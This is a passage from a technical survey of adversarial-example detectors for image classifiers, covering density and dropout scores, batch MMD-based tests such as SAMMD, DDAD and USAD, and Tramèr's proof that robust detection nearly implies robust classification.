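Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran the best-known test of density and uncertainty on larger networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, they examined ten detectors from seven papers, including both of Feinman and colleagues' scores. Three of the others trained a second network to recognise attacks, and three used principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions in which it varies most. Of the remaining two, one compared batches of images statistically and the other blurred the input.

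Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors had believed, even against an attacker who used a strong attack without knowing about the detector. An adaptive attacker could evade all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two made a real difference only on simple data such as MNIST.

The density score failed on CIFAR-10 even against attacks that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner found that for 80% of images, the closest adversarial example had a higher density than the clean original. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92.4% of CW images. The results probably differ because the density of adversarial examples depends on how the attacker makes them and on the network's features. Feinman and colleagues used a CW variant that changes few pixels, with a large average L2 distance of 2.70, on a network with 82.6% accuracy.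 Carlini and Wagner minimised the L2 distance and used a network with 91.5% accuracy.

On MNIST, the density score detected ordinary CW images. The attack evaded the detector once the attacker also aimed for a normal density, but the average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice it. The attacker didn't need the defender's stored data, because a density estimate built from a separate 5% of the training images worked just as well. Carlini and Wagner suspect that the score helps on MNIST because it is effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier, a type already known to resist attacks on simple digits.

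Dropout uncertainty held up better at first. It caught 75% of ordinary CW images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of images from a first adaptive attack, but Carlini and Wagner attributed this to a badly scaled objective that made the attack's search unreliable. The better-designed attack mentioned earlier evaded the detector almost every time. The detector works only if different dropout versions of the network disagree about an adversarial example, and with enough effort an attacker can find an image that nearly all of them mislabel in the same way.

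BATer's own adaptive test fits this history. Li and colleagues noticed that PGD images produced an unusually wide spread of hidden outputs and designed an attack that limits the spread. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the AUROC from 0.971 to 0.893, which they describe as "not bad", but it lowered detection at a 1% false positive rate from 81.3% to 0.2%. On the ImageNet subset, detection at the same false positive rate fell from 72.9% to 22.1%. Li and colleagues considered the gradient of the detector's score too difficult to obtain, so their attack did not target the score directly. An attack that did might do better.

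A density score can succeed for a trivial reason. One detector based on principal components reliably separated attacked MNIST digits from clean ones because ordinary attacks slightly brighten the border pixels, which are almost always black in clean images. To evade this detector, an attacker can leave those pixels unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between attacked and clean images on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

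They attacked the density and dropout scores separately, so their results do not show exactly how much harder it is to evade both. Combining the scores at least rules out some images that would pass one alone. But clean images normally have both low variance between versions and high density under the predicted class, so an attacker's two goals are compatible. The longer version of BIM had already lowered the uncertainty of most CIFAR-10 images, although it was not designed to, and would only have needed to control the density as well.

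### Data needs, computing costs and blind spots

| Detector | What the defender needs | Work for each input | Attacked inputs it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Stored features of clean images with their labels | One pass, plus distances to the stored images of one class | Those with features close to clean examples of the wrong class |
| Predictive entropy | Any classifier with class probabilities | One pass, or many with dropout | Those labelled wrongly with high confidence |
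| Dropout variance or mutual information | A network that works with dropout | 20 to 50 passes | Those on which the sampled versions agree |
| BATer | A network with random weights, clean images of each class, and attacked images | Several passes, plus one distance per selected layer | Those with an ordinary distribution of hidden outputs |
| LiBRe | A trained network, and its training images with random noise added | One pass through the shared layers, then 20 through the last block | Those to which all the copies give similar features |

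None of the scores themselves require attacked images except BATer's. In practice, many defenders use attacked images anyway, to combine scores or choose settings.

A kernel density detector's memory use is a bigger problem than its running time. For CIFAR-10, storing 512 features for each of the 50,000 training images takes about 100 megabytes at four bytes per number. For ImageNet, with roughly 1.3 million images and the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, it takes over 10 gigabytes. A defender could store a sample of the images instead. Carlini and Wagner approximated the density with only 100 images during their attack, but an attack needs a less accurate estimate than setting a threshold for very rare false alarms does.

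Dropout, by contrast, stores nothing beyond the network but repeats the computation for every input. Carlini and Wagner found that using more than 20 passes hardly changed the result. LiBRe also uses 20 samples, but it repeats only the last block and runs the copies in parallel, so it was only slightly slower than the original network in Deng and colleagues' measurements. LiBRe's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 76.2%, while a network trained from scratch with dropout reached 74.9%.

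## Testing batches of inputs for a shift away from clean data

All the detectors described so far test one input at a time. A batch test checks whether a group of recent inputs could have come from the same distribution as clean data. Differences too faint to notice in one input can add up across a batch, but the test doesn't identify which inputs were altered.

Suppose a suspicion score is Gaussian on clean inputs and an attack raises it by half a standard deviation. At a false positive rate of 5%, a threshold on single inputs catches 13% of the attacked ones. The average of 50 scores has a standard deviation about one seventh that of a single score, so a threshold on the average catches 97% of fully attacked batches at the same false positive rate. With batches of 10, it catches 47% of them. If the attacker alters only five inputs in each batch of 50, it catches about 10% of those batches.

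### Setting the threshold by shuffling

The defender keeps a reference set $X$ of $n$ clean inputs and collects a batch $Y$ of $m$ new ones. A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution. It rejects this hypothesis if a statistic $T(X, Y)$, which measures how different the sets are, is too large. The defender doesn't know in advance how large $T$ gets by chance, so a permutation test estimates this from the data:

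1. Compute $T$ for the reference set and the batch.
2. Pool all the inputs, shuffle them, and split them again into sets of $n$ and $m$.
3. Compute $T$ for the new split, and repeat this many times.
4. Flag the batch if $T$ for the real split is among the largest values.

With $R$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : T_r \ge T(X,Y)\}}{R + 1}.$$

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shuffles 100 times and flags a batch if $p$ is at most 0.05, which means that at most four of the 100 shuffled splits match or exceed the batch's test statistic.

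If the batch is clean and the inputs are independent, the real split is just another random split, so it is equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks. It has a 5/101 chance, just under 5%, of ranking in the top five. This holds for any statistic, and the choice of statistic affects only the test's power, which is the share of attacked batches it flags.

The 5% false alarm rate is per batch. A million clean inputs make 20,000 batches of 50, which would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Those alarms would cover 50,000 clean inputs, as many as a single-input detector with a 5% false positive rate would flag. A defender who wants a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value with $R$ shuffles is $1/(R+1)$. The test will also have less power at that rate.

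### Maximum mean discrepancy

The usual statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It is the largest gap between the averages of any one function, from an allowed set of functions, over the two distributions. A kernel $k$, which measures the similarity of two inputs, determines the allowed set and gives a formula without any search:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y).$$

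Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent clean inputs, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent inputs from the distribution of the batch. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The result is 0 if the two distributions are the same. With a Gaussian kernel it is 0 only then, so with unlimited data the MMD would reveal any difference. With 50 inputs, the test's power depends heavily on the kernel.

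*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* applied this test to handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data in 2017, with a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs. For digits altered by FGSM with a budget of 0.275, batches of 50 were enough for the test to flag all 200 trials. JSMA, which changes about 20 pixels, required batches of 100. The test missed an attack on decision trees that changes about one pixel, even with batches of 500. Running the test separately for each class reduced the batch size needed for FGSM on the malware data from 50 to 10.

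The same paper measured the MMD for harmless changes to the digits. Unaltered digits gave 0.11. Mirroring them gave 0.31, slightly more than the 0.28 from FGSM with a budget of 0.07, and blurring them gave 1.02, more than the 0.60 from FGSM with a budget of 0.275. A large MMD therefore indicates that the data has changed, but the cause may not be an attack.

Carlini and Wagner then found that the test usually accepted adversarial images as clean. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced this failure on CIFAR-10 but attributed it to the way earlier researchers had used the test. A Gaussian kernel on pixels compares images poorly, and nobody had tuned its width. Their version, semantic-aware MMD or SAMMD, also compares the features that a trained classifier computes. Its kernel has the form

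$$k(x, z) = \big[(1 - \beta)\,s(x, z) + \beta\big]\,q(x, z),$$

where $s$ is the similarity of the features, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. They choose the kernel's settings to maximise $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, which approximately maximises the power.

Gao and colleagues also point out that the permutation test assumes independent inputs. An attacker who makes many altered copies of one photograph breaks that assumption. When they compared sets of such dependent images that came from the same distribution, the test raised more false alarms than its 5% setting allows. They replaced shuffling with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the observations by random weights

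$$W_t = e^{-1/l}\, W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1 - e^{-2/l}}\;\epsilon_t,$$

where each $\epsilon_t$ is a fresh Gaussian number. Neighbouring observations get similar weights, so the resampled data keep some of the original dependence, and $l$ controls how far it extends. In deployment, the more serious problem is probably dependence among clean inputs. Fifty frames from one security camera are nearly the same image, and a shuffling test could flag them without any attack.

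### A defence that repairs the flagged batch

A batch test that discards whatever it flags also discards the clean inputs in the batch. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *DDAD*, an earlier version of *One Stone, Two Birds*, by cleaning the flagged inputs instead. They train an MMD kernel on clean and attacked images, then train a denoising network to reduce the MMD between its output and clean images while keeping the labels correct. Batches with a low MMD go straight to the classifier, and the others pass through the denoiser first. The threshold comes from validation data instead of shuffling, so the false alarm rate has no guarantee.

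The theoretical argument for DDAD is that an attacker can't evade the test without weakening the attack. The classifier's error rate on attacked inputs is at most its error rate on clean inputs plus a distance between the two distributions, so making the distance small also limits the error rate. This holds for the distance in the theorem, which is the largest difference in probability over all sets of inputs. But the bound depends on the set of inputs that the classifier mislabels, which a defender can't identify without the true labels. DDAD measures the MMD instead, which could stay small while the error rate is high.

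On CIFAR-10, DDAD kept 67.5% accuracy against an attack on the whole defence at 8/255, compared with 63.4% for the best classifier with the same architecture trained on attacked images. It labelled 94.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 87.5%. The comparison favours DDAD because it processed 100 images together, all attacked or all clean, while the other classifier handled each image on its own. In mixed batches, DDAD's accuracy dropped from over 90% to about 80% as the attacked share rose from zero to 30%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the test often passes a mostly clean batch as clean, so its attacked images reach the classifier without repair.

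They also found that DDAD's accuracy on clean images became stable only with batches of more than 100. A service that receives images one at a time would have to queue them until it had enough, and the wait would be longer on services with less traffic.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much SAMMD depends on batch size. In one experiment, it flagged 91% of attacked batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. Their own test, USAD, is meant to work with smaller batches.

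### Variance discrepancy

USAD replaces the MMD between features with two other statistics. Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features spread within each set. For a batch $Y$ and a Gaussian kernel of width $b$, the spread is

$$V(Y) = 1 - \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(y_i) - \phi(y_j)\|^2}{b^2}\right),$$

which is one minus the average similarity of two different inputs in the batch. It is near 0 if all the features nearly coincide and near 1 if they are far apart. The statistic is the squared difference

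$$\mathrm{VD} = \big(V(X) - V(Y)\big)^2,$$

so the test can flag a batch that is too tightly clustered as well as one that is too scattered.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the MMD is insensitive to spread because it compares averages. This is too strong, since the averages are of kernel functions, which also reflect the shape of a distribution. Suppose each input has a single feature, Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean data, and the kernel is $\exp(-d^2/4)$ for two features at distance $d$. The exact values are:

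| Distribution of the batch | MMD² | VD |
|---|---|---|
| Same as clean | 0 | 0 |
| Mean moved to 2 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Standard deviation doubled | 0.085 | 0.068 |

The MMD responds to the wider spread, but much less than to the shifted mean, so random variation in a small batch can easily hide the effect of the wider spread. On real features, Zhou and colleagues found that clean and attacked batches differed clearly in spread, but their MMD values largely overlapped.

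The table also shows that VD can't detect an attack that moves all the features without changing their spread, because VD stays at 0. Adding the MMD to USAD would cover this case. But when Zhou and colleagues tried it at a budget of 1/255, power fell from 76.9% to 61.1%, apparently because the MMD added more random variation than information.

### Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy

The other statistic in USAD, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures the response to noise. For each input, the test makes $K = 200$ copies with Gaussian noise $\delta_k$ of standard deviation 1/255 and computes the covariance of their features,

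$$\Sigma_x = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\phi(x+\delta_k) - \bar\phi_x\big)\big(\phi(x+\delta_k) - \bar\phi_x\big)^\top,$$

where $\bar\phi_x$ is their average. This matrix records how far the features move in each direction and which of them move together. Every input in the reference set and the batch gets its own matrix, and PCD is the squared MMD between the two collections of matrices. The log-odds test also adds noise but records the average movement of the logits, which the covariance leaves out.

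Zhou and colleagues used a classifier with two-dimensional inputs to check that VD and PCD measure different things. When they spread the batch out but kept it at a fixed distance from the decision boundary, VD rose from 0.004 to 0.218 and PCD stayed at zero. When they kept the spread fixed and moved the batch closer to the boundary, from a distance of 0.5 to 0.02, PCD rose from zero to 1.64 and VD stayed at about 0.003.

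Many attacked images don't lie near a boundary, as Roth and colleagues' experiment with PGD images showed. PCD doesn't strictly need them to, because it compares whole collections of responses. A batch that is unusually stable under noise therefore also differs from the clean set, which protects PCD from the reversal that made dropout detectors fail.

### Combining the two statistics

USAD puts VD and PCD into a vector $v$ and computes

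$$T = v^\top S^{-1} v,$$

where $S$ is the covariance of the two statistics when both sets are clean. The defender estimates $S$ in advance by repeatedly drawing pairs of sets from clean data. The formula has the same form as the squared Mahalanobis distance, applied here to two scores of a batch. Suppose both scores equal 2, in units of their standard deviation on clean data. If they are uncorrelated, $T$ is 8. If their correlation is 0.5, $T$ is 5.3, because part of the evidence is the same. The permutation test then sets the threshold for $T$.

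The table shows the power on CIFAR-10 against PGD at 4/255. Every image in an attacked batch had fooled the classifier, a small ResNet. MMD-DUAL is an earlier test that combines several kernels.

| Test | Batch of 10 | Batch of 20 | Batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 83.2% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% |
| PCD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 100% |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% |

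At the smallest batch size here, all the detection comes from VD, but how well VD works depends on the network. On a wider ResNet, with the same attack and budget and a batch size of 50, it flagged only 32.1% of batches, while PCD flagged 93.7% and USAD 95.9%. Using both statistics is therefore safer when it is unclear which one will work. It takes more computing time, since a USAD test on 50 CIFAR-10 images took 0.13 seconds and VD alone took 0.016.

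Smaller budgets make detection harder. These are USAD's results for batches of 50, where AutoAttack is a standard bundle of several attacks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | ImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 29.8% | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| BIM | 21.9% | 98.5% | 100% | 19.6% | 63.4% | 98.9% |
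| CW | 52.8% | 85.0% | 100% | 64.0% | 98.0% | 100% |
| FGSM | 81.0% | 84.2% | 98.7% | 13.5% | 31.2% | 96.6% |
| PGD | 66.3% | 92.5% | 100% | 21.7% | 81.3% | 99.4% |

SAMMD's power at 4/255 ranged from 40% to 99% across the same attacks and datasets. USAD's exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, because its power against PGD at 2/255 was 77.9% instead of 92.5% in another experiment in the same paper with the same type of network, attack and batch size.

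USAD also flagged every batch of attacks that Zhou and colleagues built on other networks at 4/255. All these results come from USAD's inventors, and Feng Liu co-authored SAMMD, DDAD and USAD, so independent tests would be valuable.

### When most of the batch is clean

An attacker can also hide altered inputs among clean ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a budget of 8/255 and a reference set of 100 images:

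| Share of attacked images | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | none attacked | 6.1% | 6.7% |

The test flags 6.7% of 1,000-image batches that contain ten attacked images, barely more than the 5% allowed for clean batches. The combination can also hide a useful signal. In a separate test at 4/255, with ten attacked images in a batch of 50, VD alone flagged 77.8% of batches, while USAD flagged only 35.0%.

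Zhou and colleagues give an approximate rule for the data needed. If a share $\eta$ of the batch is attacked and the attack changes the measured quantity by $\Delta$, reliable detection requires

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\eta^2 \Delta^2$$

to exceed a constant that depends on the error rates. Halving the attacked share therefore requires about four times as large an effective sample, $nm/(n+m)$. With 100 reference images, this is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it can never reach 100. The small reference set probably explains why power levels off in the table. With 10,000 reference images, a batch of 1,000 would have an effective sample of 909, and most defenders have that many clean images. Comparing all the pairs would take much more computing, though.

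### Attackers who know the test

For the adaptive test, Zhou and colleagues changed PGD so that it also reduced the statistic it had to evade. The results are for CIFAR-10 at 4/255:

| Test | Ordinary PGD, batch of 10 | Adaptive PGD, batch of 10 | Ordinary PGD, batch of 50 | Adaptive PGD, batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
| PCD | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
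| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

VD loses the most, presumably because the attacker has to match only one number, the average spread. Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger batches restore detection, since more data makes any remaining difference clearer. That holds only if the attack leaves a difference that the statistics can measure.

The other adaptive test, which used a version of CW, lowered USAD's power further, to 44.8% on batches of 50 images that were all attacked. This attack ran for 200 steps, instead of the five used for PGD. It changed the images by an average L2 distance of only 0.072, about a twelfth of what a budget of 4/255 allows, so it could have changed them much more. It also used a single fixed weight for evading the detector, and a better choice might lower the power further. The single-input detector by Wang and colleagues caught none of the images from a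 version of the attack aimed at it. USAD did better, but it had 50 attacked images for each decision.

### What "uncertainty" means in USAD

The name stands for "uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection". Zhou and colleagues call the spread of features "global uncertainty" and the response to noise "local uncertainty", but neither statistic measures uncertainty about a label. For example, fifty clear photographs from ten classes can have widely spread features, while fifty near-identical photographs of one ambiguous animal have almost no spread, even though the classifier's confidence is high for every image in the first batch and may be low for every image in the second. Predictive entropy would rank the two batches in the opposite order.

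The scores described as uncertainty differ in what they vary:

| Score | What varies | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance | The sampled network | Change in the class probabilities for one input |
| LiBRe | The copy of the last block | Change in the features of one input |
| PCD | The noise added to the input | Change in the features of one input, compared across two sets |
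| VD | The input itself | Distances between the features of different inputs |

VD belongs with the distance detectors because the average similarity of one input to the rest of its batch is, up to a constant factor, a kernel density estimate that uses the batch in place of the training data. $V(Y)$ is therefore one minus the batch's average density under this estimate. PCD is closer to the noise tests. Its only link to uncertainty about the label is that features may respond more strongly near a decision boundary.

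USAD's results compare one way of using feature distances, the MMD, with another way of using them and a noise test. They therefore don't show that measuring a classifier's doubt works better than measuring distance.

### Alarms without an attack

The permutation test detects any difference that its statistic responds to, including harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. VD flagged 9.8% of these clean batches and PCD flagged 7.8%, rather than the expected 5%. With thresholds high enough to flag only 1% of these batches, the tests still detected more than 99.5% of the fully attacked PGD batches at 4/255. But setting those thresholds requires a sample of the harmless shift in advance, and real traffic might differ from CIFAR-10 much more than CIFAR-10.1 does.

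A change in the mix of classes could be a bigger problem for VD. Suppose images of the same class have an average similarity of 0.8 and images of different classes have a similarity of 0. A reference set with ten equally common classes then has a spread of 0.92, because only one pair in ten shares a class. A batch of only cats has a spread of 0.2, so the test would almost certainly flag it even though every image is clean and correctly labelled.

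The test can't detect a lone attacked input. $V(Y)$ isn't defined for a batch of one, and in a larger batch a single altered image barely changes the average. The expected perturbation score is one way to apply an MMD kernel to single inputs, but it needs its own threshold and loses the permutation guarantee. Zhou and colleagues instead suggest ranking the inputs in a flagged batch by how much each contributes to the statistic. The ranking could help an investigator decide where to look first, although they prove nothing about its accuracy.

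The reference set also has to match current traffic. If the camera, season or user population changes, an old reference set makes clean batches look shifted. Updating the set from recent traffic fixes this but can add undetected attacks to it, which would make later attacks of the same kind look more like clean data.

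## Why a robust detector would imply a robust classifier

Batch tests need many altered inputs at once, so a defender who has to judge each input separately still needs a single-input detector. Such a detector can reject an altered photograph of a cat without working out that it shows a cat, which a robust classifier must do. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the detector's job is nonetheless easier by only a factor of two in perturbation distance, if computing time doesn't matter. A defender can use a detector that withstands every attack within a distance $\epsilon$ to build a classifier that withstands every attack within $\epsilon/2$. The classifier may take an enormous amount of computing to run, but it needs no new training data.

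### The theorem and its proof

In this theorem, "detector" means the whole system, which either labels an input or rejects it. A detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a clean example $x$ with true label $y$ if it labels $x$ as $y$ and, for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either outputs $y$ or rejects the input. Rejecting a clean example counts as a failure, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust.

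The new classifier handles an input $\hat x$ as follows:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector accepts, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all points within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label.
3. If no such point exists, it returns a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ to $\hat x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away, and the detector is robust on $x$. The clean original is within reach of the search and the detector accepts it, so the search can't come up empty. It may find a different accepted point $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

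$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon.$$

Within that distance, a robust detector gives every point it accepts the label $y$, so the classifier returns $y$ whichever accepted point it finds. The same reasoning applies to step 1, where $x'$ is $\hat x$ itself.

For example, suppose the inputs are points on a line, with a clean cat at 0 and a clean dog at 10. A detector labels everything below 1 "cat" and everything above 9 "dog", and rejects the rest, so it is robust at distance 8. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted points only between 0 and 1, and returns "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 6, which is beyond the guarantee, the search runs from 2 to 10 and returns "dog".

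Tramèr compares this to the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The argument applies to each clean example separately, so the error rates carry over from the detector to the classifier. If the detector fails on a share $\beta$ of clean examples at distance $\epsilon$, the classifier fails on at most the same share at distance $\epsilon/2$. The classifier's error rate on the clean examples themselves is no higher than the detector's, because it copies the detector's label whenever the detector gives one.

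Most of the computation is in step 2. For a detector robust at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the classifier may have to consider changes of up to four brightness steps in either direction for each of the image's 3,072 values. That gives $9^{3072}$ candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient-based search could be far faster, and any accepted point it found would have the right label, but it might not find one.

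### The converse

A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ also yields a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input if the classifier labels any point within $\epsilon/2$ of it differently, and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

If the classifier is robust on $x$, every point within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$ has the label $y$, so the detector accepts $x$. If an attacker moves $x$ to $\hat x$, up to $\epsilon$ away, the point halfway between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, and the classifier labels it $y$. The detector accepts $\hat x$ only if $\hat x$ has the same label as the halfway point, so if it accepts $\hat x$, the label is $y$. In the cat and dog example, a classifier with its boundary at 5 is robust at distance 4. Rejecting everything within 4 of that boundary produces the detector described above.

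Tramèr states both results for any measure of distance, but this proof needs a halfway point, which always exists in the L2 and L-infinity norms.

Conversely, a robust classifier would imply a robust detector, but the detector would be less accurate on clean images than the classifier. The detector accepts a clean image only if the classifier gives every nearby image the same label, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack. If a classifier labels 94% of clean images correctly but only 74% under attack, the detector would reject or mislabel 26% of clean images.

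### From a detection rate to an implied classifier

Papers on detectors rarely report robustness in this form. Tramèr therefore adds up the three ways to fail, which gives a lower bound:

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \ge 1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{clean error rate}).$$

The sum counts some images twice, so the real claim may be stronger.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector has a false positive rate of 2% and misses 3% of attacks at 8/255, and its classifier mislabels 5% of clean images. Together they have a robust accuracy with detection of at least 90%, and the theorem implies that there is a classifier with at least 90% accuracy under any attack at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without external data reached about 79% at 4/255.

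The best result is now higher, but its value at 4/255 is uncertain. The public ranking RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255, and in April 2026 its leading model had an accuracy of 73.7% under attack and 93.7% on clean images. The model's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between the two. If it were halfway, at about 84%, the imagined detector would still imply a classifier that beats the record, by six points instead of eleven. The leading model also trained on 300 million synthetic images. The theorem's classifier uses no more data than the detector did, so a fairer comparison for a detector trained only on CIFAR-10 is a classifier trained on the same data.

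Human vision is presumably a robust classifier, so the existence of one would not be surprising, but an explicit recipe that needs only an existing detector and more computing at test time would be. Current methods seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. Networks trained on attacked images can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training set, yet they do much worse on new images. A detector with a very strong result has therefore either led to a breakthrough in classification that its inventors didn't mention, or it is weaker than they think.

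### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and in 12 cases the reported results implied a classifier better than the best one known. Earlier sections described seven of the 14, which use likelihood, distance, noise or a detector for each class. The table compares the accuracy each would imply at half its budget with that of the best classifier at the time.

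| Detector | Data and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimensionality (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST, L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| One detector per class (Yin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L2 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Density and dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
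| Generative classifier (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| Log-odds under noise (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Noise and boundary (Yu and colleagues) | ImageNet, L-infinity 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Besides the log-odds test, the only exception was a detector by Jha and colleagues, which implied 30% robust accuracy on ImageNet, where the best classifier had 55%. Tramèr describes the 12 detectors' implied results as far beyond the state of the art. That is accurate for Mahalanobis and intrinsic dimensionality, but not for the last row, where the gap is two percentage points.

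Most of the implausible results come from tests on a fixed set of attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treats each such result as an estimate of the worst case, as many of the papers do. Weak adaptive tests can also mislead. Raghuram and colleagues reported in 2021 that, under an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 4, their detector missed at most 19% of attacks at a false positive rate of 20%. With a clean error rate of 5%, these figures imply a classifier with at least 56% accuracy at an L2 distance of 2, where the best classifier had 10%. On MNIST they allowed an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often submit a genuine image of another digit.

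Passing the check is no evidence that a detector works. The log-odds test passed, but its detection rate later fell to 0% under a better adaptive attack. It probably passed only because Roth and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack themselves and reported the lower detection rate. Their results for ordinary attacks alone would have implied about 95% accuracy at 4/255.

### What the theorem leaves open

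The theorem doesn't cover oblivious attackers, because robustness here means withstanding every input within the budget. A detector that catches all ordinary attacks but no adaptive ones isn't robust in this sense, though it could still be useful against people who run published attacks unchanged. An AUROC alone isn't enough for the check either, because it doesn't fix a false positive rate or a miss rate. The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which rules out the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers.

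Results that limit every classifier, however slow, also apply to detectors. For instance, Tsipras and colleagues proved that in certain tasks an accurate classifier can't also be robust at a given distance, and the theorem implies the same conflict for detectors at twice that distance. (Tramèr's text says half the distance, which doesn't follow.) Some other results show only that no fast method can find a robust classifier. In those tasks a fast, robust detector could still exist, because it would imply only a slow robust classifier. Tramèr thinks a fast version of the construction is implausible, at least by this route.

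Many detectors in this family are random, but the proof assumes a detector that always gives the same answer for the same input. Tramèr remarks that the results extend easily to random detectors but doesn't show how. If the attacker sees the random draws before choosing the input, each draw gives a deterministic detector and the proof applies unchanged. If the draws come afterwards, as they usually do for noise tests and dropout, step 2 has a problem because, for any one draw, the search may find a rare point which that draw mislabels.

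When the detector is random, the classifier can search for a point to which the detector gives one label with probability above one half, over its own random draws. Suppose that, for every attack within $\epsilon$ on a clean example, the detector fails with probability below one half. The clean original then qualifies, and any other qualifying point within $\epsilon$ of it must have the right label. If the worst-case failure probability averages $\beta$ over clean examples, at most a share $2\beta$ of them can have a failure probability of one half or more. A random detector that fails 5% of the time therefore still implies a classifier that fails at most 10% of the time.

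The theorem does not cover batch tests. One could apply it to a batch of 50 images by treating the batch as a single large input, but the test would then have to reject every batch in which an attack had changed even one label. No batch test comes close to this, because a single altered image barely changes the statistic.

### Gains from more computing power

The classifier in Tramèr's proof does its extra work after it receives the input. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) studied the separate question of whether such work can make a defence more robust. They compared detecting an adversarial input with mitigating it, which means answering correctly anyway, and found the two equivalent for classification. They also constructed a generative task, in which one input has many valid answers, and showed under several cryptographic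 assumptions that mitigation is possible for it but detection is not.

They have since rewritten the paper with a third author. In the version of October 2026, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, measure each side's computing power by the size of its circuits. For every classification task that a modest circuit can learn, they prove that at least one of these exists:

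- an attack of size about $S$ that fools every defender much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$, without the defender being able to tell attacked inputs from natural ones
- a defence of size about $S$ that holds against every attacker much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$.

The defence in the proof resembles the detectors that compare classifiers. It secretly tosses a coin to choose between two checks. One uses a mixture of small defenders to flag suspicious inputs, and the other flags inputs that this mixture labels differently from the published model. A disagreement proves that at least one of them is wrong only because each input has one correct label. In a generative task, two different answers can both be valid, so the proof doesn't apply.

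Gluch and colleagues measure success differently from Tramèr. Their attacker may submit any input, however far from a clean one. Their defence succeeds if it answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or if it flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs. They point out that Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply to this definition. The guarantee can also be very weak in practice. In one of their examples, the defence succeeds if it mislabels no more than 54% of the attacker's inputs, or if the two flag rates differ by at least 0.001. If the defence flags about half of all inputs, detecting a difference that small would take around a million inputs.

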